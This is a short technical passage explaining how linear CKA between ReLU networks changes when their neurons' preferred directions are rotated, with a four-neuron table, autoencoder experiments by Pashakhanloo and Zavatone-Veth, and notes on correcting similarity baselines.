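In their simplest example, four ReLU neurons represent a direction in the plane. Each neuron responds most to its own preferred direction, and these directions are 90 degrees apart. The first can be at any angle. The table shows the activations when it is at 0 and at 45 degrees.

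| Direction | Starting at 0° | Starting at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| Up | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Left | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Down | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

A linear readout can recover every direction perfectly from either network. But the inner product between neighbouring directions is 0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second, and linear CKA between the two networks is 0.82. Allowing all invertible linear maps would still not make the networks equivalent, because the activations for right and left add up to the same vector as those for up and down in the second network but not in the first.

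Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that this kind of shift never affects performance on a task that respects the symmetry, provided the readout shifts too. They also trained 1,000 small autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character, varying the starting angle between runs. CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their starting angles grew (correlation −0.91), but the angle had no clear relation to reconstruction error (correlation 0.03).

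More neurons can reduce the effect. If each neuron responds to half of all directions, the largest possible change in the cosine similarity between two inputs a quarter turn apart is 0.5 with four neurons and about 0.025 with 16. But training sometimes made 15 neurons line up in only four directions, and the effect returned. CKA also changed with rotation in three pretrained image models. This doesn't show that the effect matters for them, because recognizing objects may depend on their orientation.

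If the symmetry is known and the inputs cover it evenly, a researcher can shift the inputs of one network through every angle and report the best score. The chance baseline must then include the same search. For natural images, the symmetries are usually unknown, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth know of no general way to account for them.
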